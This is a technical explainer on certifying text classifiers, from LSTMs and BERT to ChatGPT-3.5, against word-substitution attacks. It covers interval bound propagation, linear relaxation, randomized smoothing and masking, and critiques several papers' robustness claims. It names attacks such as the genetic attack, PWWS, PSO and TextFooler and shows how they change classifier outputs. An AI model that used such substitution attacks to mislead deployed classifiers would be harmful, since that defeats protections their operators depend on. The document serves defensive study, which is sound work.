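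Transformers, the family of attention-based networks that includes BERT, also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the results by the standard deviation. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 3 and each can shift by up to 0.2, IBP bounds the standard deviation between 0.49 and 1.17, and the third normalised number between 0.51 and 2.86. But when three numbers are normalised this way, none can exceed √2, or about 1.41. If each number can shift by up to 0.5, IBP's lower bound for the standard deviation drops to 0, although the true value never falls below 0.41. The upper bound for the third normalised number is then infinite, or very large if the program adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

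### Lines instead of constants

IBP stores two constants for each number in the network. Linear relaxation instead stores two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the number and one that is never below it. Opposite effects of the same word can then cancel when the program adds the functions. A rotation is linear, so in the example above this method would find the true limits of ±1 at any of the listed depths.

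Activation functions need an approximation. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u], with l below zero and u above it. On that interval, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) is never below the ReLU:

ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l)

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is never above it.

For the "great film" classifier, IBP puts s₁ + s₂ in [0, 5] and s₂ − s₁ in [−4, 1]. The first ReLU never receives a negative input, so it changes nothing. For the second, the line gives ReLU(s₂ − s₁) ≤ 0.2 (s₂ − s₁) + 0.8. Substituting this into the score gives

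score ≥ (s₁ + s₂) − 0.2 (s₂ − s₁) − 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.2 s₁ + 0.8 s₂ − 0.3

Each word now contributes separately to the bound, so the program can look up the word with the lowest contribution at each position. "Great" contributes 3.2, "good" 2.0 and "grand" 1.6, while "film" contributes 0.8 and "movie" 1.2. The lowest total is 1.6 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.1, which certifies the prediction. The true minimum is 2.5, and IBP's bound was −0.5.

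Xu and colleagues work through a slightly deeper example, a network with two hidden layers of two units each. IBP bounds the network's output within [−56, 32]. Linear functions traced from the output back to the input bound it within [−42, 24.3]. Checking the points where the ReLUs switch on or off gives the true range, [−33, 18.9]. The IBP interval is therefore 1.7 times as wide as the true range, and the linear interval is 1.3 times as wide.

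The extra precision requires more computation. Each line depends on l and u, so the program must first find limits for the input of every ReLU. Finding those with linear functions too would require a separate backward calculation for every hidden unit, which is too slow for training. Xu and colleagues therefore train with IBP limits inside the network and use linear functions to bound only the final output. Earlier researchers had derived the linear functions by hand for each type of network, but Xu and colleagues' software derives them automatically for any network built from common operations, much as other software derives gradients.

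### Loss fusion

Training needs a bound on the loss, and the usual route to it is to bound the correct label's lead over every other label. With K labels, this multiplies the cost of the backward calculation by about K. Loss fusion avoids this by treating the loss as the network's last layer, so that there is only one number to bound. If mₖ is the correct label's lead over label k, with a lead of 0 over itself, the cross-entropy is

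loss = log S, where S = Σ exp(−mₖ)

The program bounds S from above with linear functions and takes the logarithm. (The main text of the paper calls this a lower bound on S, but the proof in its appendix is for an upper bound, which is what training requires.)

Xu and colleagues timed a seven-layer convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, an image dataset with 200 labels, using the largest batches that fitted in memory. Loss fusion cut the time per epoch from 196 times that of standard training to 4.4 times. It can save little time in sentiment analysis, which has only two labels.

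Loss fusion can also loosen the bound. Xu and colleagues prove that it is at least as tight as the usual route if both start from the same limits on the leads, but they note that this condition generally fails in practice. In the two-word example, the bound of 2.1 on the score gives an upper limit of 0.12 on the loss without loss fusion. With loss fusion, the program first draws a line above exp(−score) between IBP's limits for the score, −0.5 and 5.5. That line is far above the curve in the middle, so the upper limit on the loss rises to 0.66. This is still better than the 0.97 from IBP alone, but most of the improvement is lost.

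### An LSTM and a Transformer on single sentences

Xu and colleagues tested linear relaxation on SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They built the substitution sets with Jia and colleagues' code, but limited the number of words that may change to between one and six. They handle this limit with dynamic programming, which works for any network because it requires only a linear function of the input, whereas Huang and colleagues' simplex requires an affine first layer. Xu and colleagues also report that the simplex gives looser bounds than letting every word change on a Transformer whose first layer handles each word separately.

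Both networks were small, with one layer and a hidden size of 64. The LSTM was bidirectional, and the Transformer had four attention heads. Xu and colleagues cut every text to 32 words. They also removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, which they say made verification easier and kept clean accuracy comparable.

Training lasted 25 epochs. During the first 10, the boxes around the words grew to full size while the training objective shifted gradually from the linear bound to the IBP bound. The last 15 epochs used IBP alone. IBP does not account for the budget in these networks, so during those epochs the networks trained against changes to every word. Testing used the linear bounds and the experiment's actual budget.

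The table gives percentages. The rows for robust training are averages of five runs with a training budget of six.

| Network and training | Bound used in testing | Clean | Certified, 1 change | Certified, 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, standard | IBP | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LSTM, standard | linear | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM, IBP | IBP | 79.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| LSTM, linear then IBP | linear | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
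| Transformer, standard | IBP | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transformer, standard | linear | 82.0 | 65.0 | 38.7 |
| Transformer, IBP | IBP | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer, linear then IBP | linear | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

The choice of bound matters most for the Transformer with standard training. IBP certifies almost nothing on it, while linear bounds certify 65.0% of the sentences against one change and 38.7% against six. So this network was already fairly robust to a few substitutions, but IBP was too loose to show it. For this test, Xu and colleagues also used linear functions for the limits inside the network, which takes longer than the mixture they trained with.

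The same method certifies nothing on the LSTM with standard training, slightly worse than IBP. CROWN chooses the slope α of each ReLU's lower line to fit that ReLU's interval, and the resulting bound can be looser than IBP's constant one. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping α at 0 makes the ReLU relaxation provably tighter than IBP's. An LSTM is even harder to bound because it needs lines for sigmoids, tanhs and the products of its gates.

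After robust training, the tighter method adds little. Its advantage on the LSTM is 0.4 points, much smaller than the standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. Its 0.8-point advantage on the Transformer is more convincing, since those runs varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. But the two Transformer results differ in both training and testing, so part of the 0.8 points may come from testing with a better bound. Xu and colleagues don't report results for networks trained with IBP alone and tested with linear bounds.

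One LSTM and one Transformer were trained on the linear bound until the end, with a budget of one word change. That budget should have suited a test with one change, but the LSTM reached 77.3%, compared with 78.2% for IBP training, and the Transformer reached 77.0%, compared with 76.9%. Both did worse than IBP training when more words could change, and the LSTM fell to 72.0% against six changes. These are single runs, but they fit the image results in which training with looser bounds often produced better networks.

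After the usual robust training, certified accuracy barely depends on the budget. The LSTM in the table has the same certified accuracy, to one decimal place, at every budget from one to six. Training had ended by letting every word change, so a budget at test time could only help if the bound was close to failing, which seems to have been rare.

These results don't settle whether recurrence itself held back Jia and colleagues' LSTM. Here the LSTM's certified accuracy is within a point of the Transformer's, but on sentences of at most 32 words. Film reviews are much longer, and neither study directly compares an LSTM with a Transformer on them.

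### Following a recurrent network's state

IBP can take a budget into account if it keeps a separate interval for each number of changes made so far. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni do this in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021), a successor to their work on combined edits. For substitutions, let H(i, j) be a box that contains every state the LSTM can be in after reading i words of which exactly j have changed. There are two ways to get there:

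- from a state in H(i − 1, j), by reading the original word i
- from a state in H(i − 1, j − 1), by reading one of its substitutes

The program applies the LSTM's step to both boxes and encloses all the results in a new box, H(i, j). The number of boxes grows with the length of the text times the budget, while the number of possible texts grows much faster. For edits such as deletions or duplications, the program also counts how many of each kind it has used.

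A simpler recurrent network shows the benefit. Let its state be half the old state plus the value of the current word, starting from 0. Each original word has the value 1 and its only substitute has the value 0. After three words, plain IBP puts the state in [0, 1.75]. With at most one change, the separate boxes are as follows:

| Words read | No change | One change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
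| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 to 1.5 |

The lower limit rises from 0 to 0.75, which is exact. The box still includes 1, a state in the middle that no single change produces. In a real LSTM, such extra points enter the next step's calculation and widen later boxes. This may be one reason why the method performs poorly with larger budgets. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) describes it as effective for only up to two word substitutions, with much worse performance beyond that.

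Zhang and colleagues use these boxes for both training and certification. Other verifiers only check networks that are already trained. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) computes linear bounds for recurrent networks, and *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does so for Transformers. Such a verifier can reveal robustness a network already has, as the linear bounds did for the ordinary SST-2 Transformer, but it can't make a fragile network robust.

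### Penalising the derivatives

Bouri and Saoud take a different approach and limit how fast the network's outputs can change. A growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input number j, an upper limit on the size of the derivative:

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every allowed x

If a substitution changes input number j by δⱼ, output i can change by at most

Σ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|, summing over j

Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and all the entries of M. This makes the network less sensitive to any change in its input, not just to synonym substitutions.

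This inequality can certify a prediction if M covers the whole network. In the "great film" example, a change of 1 in s₁ can change the score by at most 2, and a change of 1 in s₂ by at most 1. Replacing "great" can therefore lower the score by at most 2, and replacing "film" by at most 3. The original score is 4.5, so the lower bound is 4.5 − 2 − 3 = −0.5, which is too low to certify the prediction. The formula uses the size of each change but not its direction, so it subtracts 3 for "film" even though "movie" never lowers the score in this example.

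Bouri and Saoud tested the method on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions and answers sorted into ten topics, with 1.4 million training texts and 50,000 test texts. They attacked 1,000 random test texts from each collection with the genetic attack, PWWS, and PSO. PSO also searches over combinations but takes its substitutes from a different dictionary.

On film reviews, a convolutional network trained with the method had 90.2% clean accuracy, slightly above the 89.7% from standard training. Its accuracy was 76.3% under PWWS, 76.6% under the genetic attack and 84.3% under PSO. An IBP-trained network of the same kind had 81.7% clean accuracy and about 76% under all three attacks. Training an LSTM that reads in both directions took 25 seconds per epoch, compared with almost five minutes for IBP. If independent tests confirm these figures, the method is an attractive practical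 defence, because it doesn't reduce clean accuracy on reviews. It did less well on S4, a newer kind of network that also updates a state word by word. S4's accuracy was between 42.6% and 52.6% under three attacks, about what a classifier would get by always giving the same label.

The paper also claims 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but this is the accuracy under PSO. Bouri and Saoud define only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and they report no calculation comparing the growth bound with the network's margin on each text. The 84.3% is therefore the share of texts on which one search found no error, which doesn't prove that no variant in the full perturbation set causes one. If PWWS and PSO had drawn on the same substitutes, the PWWS result would mean that at least 23.7% of the texts had a harmful variant, ruling out a certified accuracy of 84.3%. They used different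 dictionaries, however, so the 84.3% doesn't measure robustness to the substitutes available to PWWS.

For the LSTM, the matrix they compute could not provide such a proof anyway, because it covers only the last step in each reading direction. A substitution early in the review changes the state that reaches the last step, and the matrix doesn't limit how large that change can be.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the first derivatives change. If Tᵢⱼₖ is an upper limit on the size of the second derivative of output i with respect to inputs j and k, their bound on the change in the output is

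Σ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

The new bound is never tighter than the old one for the same network, although they present it as a tighter guarantee. The first sum is already a valid bound by itself, and the second can't be negative. A second-derivative term would be useful if the first sum used the network's actual derivatives at the original text, with their signs, instead of the largest values they could have anywhere. The extra penalty may still help training by making the network smoother.

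Their main result is 90.7% certified accuracy for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points more than with first derivatives alone. This again equals the accuracy under PSO. It is far above the network's clean accuracy of 63.3%, but only because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had already classified correctly. The 2025 paper describes no such selection, yet the 2026 paper copies its figures as the baseline.

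Multiplying each new figure by the network's clean accuracy gives an estimate for all texts that is comparable with the older figures. The table shows accuracy under PSO, in percent.

| Data and network | IBP training | First derivatives | First and second, as reported | First and second, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, convolutional | 75.9 | 84.3 | 92.3 | 73 |
| Reviews, LSTM | 67.6 | 84.3 | 92.4 | 82 |
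| Topics, convolutional | 54.8 | 67.3 | 90.7 | 57 |
| Topics, LSTM | 47.0 | 68.6 | 89.8 | 60 |

By this estimate, the second-derivative penalty makes the result worse in all four cases, and it does so under the other two attacks as well. The estimate assumes that the 2025 figures count every text. Much of the loss comes from lower clean accuracy. On Yahoo! Answers, the convolutional network's clean accuracy is 9.5 points lower with this penalty than with first derivatives alone.

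### Nothing yet at the size of BERT

Xu and colleagues' one-layer Transformer is the largest language model that any of these methods has proved robust to a full set of word substitutions. Standard BERT has 12 layers and represents each word with 768 numbers, compared with 64 in that Transformer. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) could not obtain a usable IBP certificate for BERT.

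Bouri and Saoud report a result with BERT, which they describe as a frozen embedding layer that supplies word vectors to a smaller network. On 500 film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler, another word-substitution attack, rose from 10.3% to 90.6%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 92.1%. But the growth bound starts at BERT's output and doesn't limit how much a substitution can change that output, so it provides no certificate for the combined model.

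No one appears to have published a certificate based on deterministic bounds for BERT under word substitutions, or for any of the much larger language models in use today. The existing word-substitution guarantees for BERT come from voting over randomly altered copies of a text, which doesn't require bounds on the values inside the network.

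## What does randomized smoothing guarantee instead?

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier built from the trained model, rather than the trained model itself. This new classifier runs the trained model, called the base model, on thousands of randomly altered copies of a text and returns the label with the most votes. Substitutions that only slightly change the pool of possible copies can't shift the votes much, regardless of how the base model works. If the winning label leads by more than the votes can shift, no allowed combination of substitutions can change the result.

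Researchers had used this idea mainly on images. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted it to word substitutions and certified networks as deep as BERT.

### How far the votes can move

Besides the substitution set S(x), SAFER gives every word x a sampling set P(x), which holds the words that the defender draws from. To make one random copy, a program replaces each word of the text with a member of its sampling set, chosen with equal probability and independently of the other words. The vote share of label c on a text X is

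g(X, c) = probability that the base model gives label c to a random copy of X

If an attacker replaces x with x′, the defender draws from P(x′) instead of P(x). The damage depends on how much the two sets overlap, so SAFER takes the smallest overlap over all substitutes:

q(x) = min |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)|, over all x′ in S(x)

The theorem assumes that P(x) and P(x′) always have the same size. Suppose the attacker may change up to R words, and let q₁, …, q_R be the R smallest overlaps in the text. Then for every label c and every text X′ that the attacker can produce,

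|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q_X, where q_X = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R

To see why, suppose the attacker changes three words, and at each position the old and new sampling sets have ten words each, nine of them in common. At these three positions, the original text can produce 10³ = 1,000 combinations, and so can the rewritten text. They share 9³ = 729 combinations, which are equally likely for both texts and so add the same amount to both vote shares. Only the other 271 can change a vote share, so it can move by at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

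An attack could lower the correct label's share and raise a rival's at the same time. Ye and colleagues therefore certify a text if

g(X, y) − g(X, b) > 2 q_X

where y is the correct label and b is the wrong label with the largest share. With two labels, the correct one needs a share above 0.5 + q_X, or 0.771 in the example. A share of 90% can't fall below 62.9%, but a share of 75% could fall to 47.9% and lose the vote.

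Ye and colleagues also prove that this limit is the tightest possible given only the vote shares, because for any set of shares, some base model's votes move by the full amount. SAFER's guarantee must also hold for that model, even if the actual BERT is far more stable.

The exact vote shares are unknown, because a text has too many possible copies. The program draws 5,000 copies and subtracts a margin for sampling error from the observed lead. With n copies and m labels, the true lead is at least the observed lead minus

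2 √( (log(1/δ) + log m) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Ye and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which makes the margin 0.046 for two labels. In the example, the correct label then needs at least 3,971 of the 5,000 votes.

### When every word may change

The product of overlaps shrinks quickly as more words change. With an overlap of 0.9 at each position, changing seven words gives q_X = 0.522, and even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. Yet Ye and colleagues allow every word of a film review to change at once.

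This can work because many overlaps may be exactly 1. Ye and colleagues build the sampling sets by grouping words that are linked through chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than 100 words, each member's sampling set is the whole group, so swapping one member for another leaves the pool of random copies unchanged. If a text contains only such words, q_X is 0 and any majority is enough, however long the text is.

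In a larger group, each word's sampling set contains the 100 members whose vectors are most similar to its own, so two synonyms may have slightly different sets. If they share 99 of the 100 words, q_X exceeds one half once a text contains more than 68 such positions.

The maximum size of the sampling sets trades accuracy against stability. With a convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues measured these percentages:

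| Maximum size | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 65.1 |

Larger sets overlap more, which narrows the gap between the two rows from 23 points to 2. But they put less similar words into the copies, and the base model makes more mistakes.

### Training the base model

A base model can be accurate on ordinary text and still misclassify the random copies. SAFER therefore trains it on such copies with the ordinary loss. Each training step replaces the words of the training texts with random members of their sampling sets. For BERT, Ye and colleagues trained only the top layer this way and used the rest of the network to supply features.

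This is a form of data augmentation. When Jia and colleagues trained networks with data augmentation, IBP could certify almost none of their predictions on film reviews. SAFER, however, doesn't need tight bounds inside the network. Training only has to make the base model label most of the random copies correctly, and the guarantee then follows from the overlap theorem.

On 1,250 IMDB reviews, SAFER reached 81.2% certified accuracy with a convolutional network, compared with 79.7% for IBP training with the same substitution sets. That gap could be chance on a sample of this size. With BERT, SAFER reached 87.4%, a much clearer improvement. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, SAFER certified 24.9% and IBP 14.0%. Both are low, since always giving the same rating would score 20% if the ratings were equally common.

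### Statistical and deterministic certificates

While an IBP certificate covers the trained network itself, a smoothing certificate covers only the base model's vote over randomly altered copies of a text. The base model may still misclassify a rewritten text in a single run. The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over all possible copies, so a vote over a few thousand copies could still be wrong if the correct label's true share on a rewritten text is only just above one half.

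An IBP certificate also has no statistical error, while a smoothing certificate holds with a confidence level the defender chooses. Zhao and colleagues chose 99.9%. At that level, certifying 25,000 reviews could produce up to 25 false certificates on average. The error comes from the defender's random draws, so an attacker can't increase it by searching harder. A correct smoothing certificate covers every allowed combination of substitutions, as an IBP certificate does.

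Voting takes far more computation than IBP. Zhao and colleagues drew 30,000 random samples per review and needed about 12 hours for the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, or about 1.7 seconds each. Jia and colleagues' IBP certificates took about 5 milliseconds each, on different hardware and a much smaller network. A defender can save most of the voting time by drawing fewer samples and accepting less confidence. With 300 samples and 95% confidence, Zhao and colleagues' certified accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 75.3%.

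In return, SAFER treats the base model as a black box and needs only its output labels, so it also works for models that read characters or fragments of words. IBP needs the network's parameters and a rule for bounding the output of every operation.

### Adding noise to a hidden layer

SAFER's 87.4% depends on its choice of substitution sets. Zhao and colleagues compared methods on Jia and colleagues' larger sets, without a language-model filter or a limit on the number of substitutions. Each cell gives certified accuracy, then accuracy under Dong and colleagues' convex-hull attack, both in percent. Yelp is a collection of business reviews.

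| Method | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, convolutional | 83.8 / 84.5 | 68.6 / 74.8 |
| SAFER, BERT | 80.6 / 80.6 | 69.2 / 69.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, BERT | 90.6 / 91.7 | 76.5 / 78.3 |

On these sets, SAFER with BERT barely outperforms a small IBP-trained network on IMDB and does worse on Yelp. Synonym chains in these sets join "good" and "terrible" in one giant group, so SAFER must either draw from sets that overlap too little or put unrelated words into the copies. Zhao and colleagues say the unrelated words reduced SAFER's clean accuracy on Yelp from 96% to 82%. A crude baseline that gives the whole group one representation reached 71.3% on IMDB.

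Zhao and colleagues avoid random words altogether. Their method, CISS, has these steps:

- a small convolutional network, the encoder, turns the text x into a list of numbers s(x)
- a program adds random noise from a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation σ to each number
- a decoder and BERT turn the noisy list into a label
- the label that wins most often over many draws is the answer

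The certificate again rests on overlap. If a substitution moves s(x) only a short distance, the noise around the old and new points covers mostly the same region. Let p be a lower limit, at the chosen confidence, on the correct label's vote share. The vote can't change as long as s(x) moves by at most

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the curve below it. With σ = 1, a share of 97.7% allows a distance of 2. Even a unanimous vote over 30,000 draws allows only about 3.5 at 99.9% confidence.

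This guarantee requires a proven limit on how far the allowed substitutions can move s(x). Zhao and colleagues get it from IBP. If lⱼ and uⱼ are the IBP limits on coordinate j of the encoder's output, the distance is at most

R̂ = √( Σ max(uⱼ − sⱼ, sⱼ − lⱼ)² )

and the text earns a certificate if R̂ ≤ R. For example, if the encoder has 100 output coordinates and each can move by at most 0.2, R̂ is 2.

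The encoder must therefore be shallow enough for IBP to work well, and the defender must know its parameters. BERT comes after the noise, so the defender doesn't have to compute bounds inside it. CISS combines the two kinds of certificate. Unlike SAFER, it can't be added to a finished model, because the encoder and BERT have to be trained together. Training minimises the ordinary loss on noisy lists plus a penalty whenever R̂ exceeds R or comes within a set margin of it.

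The penalty also makes the choice of σ almost irrelevant. Raising σ from 0.5 to 4 changed certified accuracy on Yelp by at most 0.3 points, because the encoder can scale its output to match the noise. Zhao and colleagues motivate the method with a theory of causation, in which averaging over noise removes the influence of features such as writing style, but the certificate doesn't depend on that theory.

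In 2023, Ye, Yin and colleagues, in *UniT*, removed the encoder and added the noise directly to BERT's word vectors. If dᵢ is the distance from word i's vector to that of its furthest substitute, the allowed substitutions can move the whole text by at most

R̂ = √( d₁² + d₂² + … + d_L² )

This distance is exact, so loose IBP bounds no longer weaken the certificate. But the distance grows with the number of replaceable words. If 100 words each have a substitute at distance 1, R̂ is 10, and certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of nearly 3.

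The same study shows how much CISS depends on its penalty. On Yelp, CISS had 93.9% clean and 88.6% certified accuracy. When the R̂ in the penalty was deliberately set too small, clean accuracy rose to 96.3% but certified accuracy fell to 0.8%.

### Weighting the votes

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, borrowed a guarantee from data protection. A randomized computation on a database is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Their method, WordDP, treats the text as the database and its words as the records. If any allowed rewriting changes each label's expected score by at most that factor, the correct label y is safe when

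score of y > e^(2ε) × score of every other label

If there are two labels and their scores add up to 1, the correct label needs a score above 0.73 for ε = 0.5 and above 0.95 for ε = 1.5. WordDP draws random rewritings of the input text and gives more weight to those on which the base model's output is close to its output on the input itself.

The proof assumes that all the words in a synonym set share that same set. If every word may change, the original and the attacked text then have the same possible rewritings, and an unweighted vote would give both the same result, as SAFER does for small groups. WordDP's weights depend on the text received, which brings the answer closer to the base model's own but introduces the factor e^(2ε). The proof is less convincing when only L words may change. A rewriting within L changes of the attacked text can be up to 2L changes from the original, so the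 two texts no longer have the same possible rewritings.

WordDP took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review, while SAFER took 230 seconds in the same tests. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to SAFER's calculation of overlaps. Much of the difference may come from how SAFER was implemented, because a program could compute each word's overlap once and store it.

### Hiding words instead of replacing them

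All these methods require the attacker's synonym list in advance. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) drops that requirement by hiding words. Each random copy keeps only k of the text's h words and has a blank marker in place of each of the others. BERT and its relative RoBERTa suit this method because they were originally trained largely to predict hidden words. The base model is trained further on texts with the same share of words hidden.

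If an attacker changes d words and a copy hides all of them, that copy is the same for the original and the attacked text. The probability that at least one changed word stays visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. In a 40-word text with 36 words hidden, five changed words give Δ = 0.427. The correct label's share can't fall by more than that, so a share above 0.927 is safe whatever the five new words are. With seven changed words, Δ exceeds one half and no certificate is possible. This is why random masking always comes with a small substitution budget, while SAFER and CISS can let every word change.

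Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of 1,000 AG News texts against any change to five words, and more than half of 1,000 SST-2 sentences against any change to two words. Hiding 90% of the words gave the best result on AG News, with 91.1% clean accuracy. On SST-2, hiding 90% left clean accuracy at 49.6%, because the few words that carry the sentiment were usually hidden. Hiding 70% gave the two-word result on SST-2, with 83.3% clean accuracy, about 9 points below the best.

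These figures rely on an approximation that weakens the guarantee. In a tighter form of the theorem, the share falls by at most βΔ, where β is the probability that the base model gives the correct label when at least one of the changed positions is visible. β depends on which positions the attacker picks, but Zeng and colleagues estimate it by averaging over random positions, find that it is close to the overall vote share p, and use p instead.

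An attacker can choose the most damaging position to change, so the approximate rule can certify a text that isn't robust. Take a ten-word text with three words visible in each copy, and suppose the base model is always right when one key word is visible and right 70% of the time when it is hidden. The correct label then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 of the votes. For one changed word Δ is 0.3, so the approximate rule gives 0.79 − 0.79 × 0.3 = 0.553, which is above one half, and issues a certificate. But if an attacker replaces the key word with one that always misleads the model, only 0.49 of the votes are correct. Setting β to 1 would avoid this error but certify fewer texts.

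Zeng and colleagues also found that accuracy under attack is a poor measure of the robustness of voting classifiers. Attacks such as TextFooler change one word at a time and measure how the scores change, but the scores barely change when the vote is nearly unanimous. On AG News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6% when the classifier counted votes and 26.1% when it averaged the base model's raw scores. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging raw scores when testing such defences.

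### Large language models

Because smoothing needs only a model's answers, it can in principle certify a language model that its owner offers only through an online interface. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tried this with ChatGPT-3.5, by then an old model. The method first has a language model rank the words of a text by importance and keeps only the top ones. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text by hiding random words and filling the gaps with similar words. It groups these copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group and counts the model's answers on the copies in it.

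The table gives the average certified radius, which is the number of changed words a certificate allows. GSM8K is a set of mathematical word problems. SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill in the hidden words. All methods ran on shortened texts, with 2,000 examples per dataset and 95% confidence.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
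| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT has the largest radius on each dataset and makes its copies about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. But the radius measures changes to the shortened text, while an attacker edits the full text. Changing one word in the full text could alter which words the language model keeps.

The proof has further gaps. It multiplies Δ by a factor γ, which should be the worst case over all attacks, but Wang and colleagues replace it with the observed vote share, much as Zeng and colleagues do with β. The proof also requires two texts to give the same copy whenever the words that differ between them are hidden. But CluCERT replaces each hidden word with one of its substitutes, so different hidden words can lead to different copies. CluCERT's formula doesn't account for this effect, as SAFER's overlaps do. The proof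 also doesn't bound how an attack could change which copies survive the grouping step.

The radii are therefore better read as a measure of the answers' stability than as proofs. For example, a model that solves the mathematical problems must change its answer when "three" becomes "five", so a real guarantee that no one-word change alters the answer would require it to get one of the two problems wrong.

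## Do the allowed substitutions keep the meaning?

A certificate is worth having only if every text in the perturbation set really has the same correct label, which is not so when "three" becomes "five" in a mathematical problem. The claim that a certified network handles every allowed rewording correctly needs three premises:

1. The network gives every allowed rewording the original's correct label.
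2. No single substitute on the lists changes the correct label.
3. Substitutes that are harmless one at a time are also harmless together.

IBP proves the first premise for each certified text. The other two concern how people read, so no calculation on the network can prove them. Jia and colleagues chose their substitution lists so that a rewritten text is "likely to be grammatical and have the same label", and they rely on the human study by Alzantot and colleagues to support this.

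### Single replacements

The appendix of Jia and colleagues' paper includes reviews that the genetic attack rewrote to fool their ordinarily trained network, using substitutions from the same lists that the certificates cover. One reviewer had put a film on the "really bad Christmas movie list", and the attack replaced "bad" with "wicked", which means evil or, in slang, excellent. Another found it "incredible" how a film came about, and the attack changed the word to "unthinkable", which sounds more like disapproval than admiration. In a third review, "talented" television actors became "genius", which keeps the praise but breaks the grammar.

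These replacements damage the meaning, but none reverses the verdict of its review. The Christmas film still "just does n't move", and its three stars still "could n't pull this one out", however a reader takes "wicked". A sentiment certificate requires only that the label stay correct, which is a much weaker requirement than preserving the meaning. The label stays correct here because the rest of the review repeats the verdict. If the whole review were "a bad film", the same replacement could leave a reader unsure.

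Pairs like "incredible" and "unthinkable" get onto the lists because each word has one vector for all its senses. Both words can mean "hard to believe", so their vectors can be close even though only "incredible" can be a compliment. The search also takes the nearest words within a distance limit, even if English has fewer synonyms for the word.

A word can have different synonyms in different senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a database that groups synonyms by sense, pairs "recommend" with "commend" when it means expressing a good opinion, and with "urge" and "advocate" when it means pushing for something. "I highly urge it" therefore uses a synonym of the wrong sense. Of 26,600 words in news articles replaced by PWWS, the greedy attack that takes its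 substitutes from WordNet, about 20% became synonyms in the right sense and 75% became synonyms in a wrong one.

Chiang and Lee also examined the counter-fitted vectors behind Jia and colleagues' lists. For each word that an attack had changed in the news articles, they took the 30 nearest neighbours and looked them up in WordNet. The average set contained:

| Relation to the original word | Words out of 30 |
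|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

Jia and colleagues use at most eight neighbours, which are closer, so their lists probably contain a larger share of synonyms. WordNet is also a strict standard for sentiment, because a substitute can change a word's meaning without changing the review's sentiment. In one of the appendix's reviews, "protagonists" replaces "actors", which is the wrong word but doesn't make the film sound better or worse.

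A tighter distance limit would remove the more remote words but would not reliably pick out synonyms. Chiang and Lee measured how well closeness separates right-sense synonyms from other candidates, on a scale where 1 is perfect and, by their account, guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.980 against antonyms, so counter-fitting separates them from synonyms as intended. It was only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.433 against other forms of the same word, because a form such as "recommends" tends to lie closer to "recommend" than a true synonym does.

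### Harmless changes that add up

Jia and colleagues' count of linked words shows that chains of neighbours connect "good" to "terrible", so the unfiltered lists can't all be harmless. Replacing the last word of "The acting is good" with its neighbour, one step at a time along such a chain, eventually gives "The acting is terrible". If no step changed the correct label, that sentence would be a positive review. Some step must therefore change the label or produce a sentence with no clear label.

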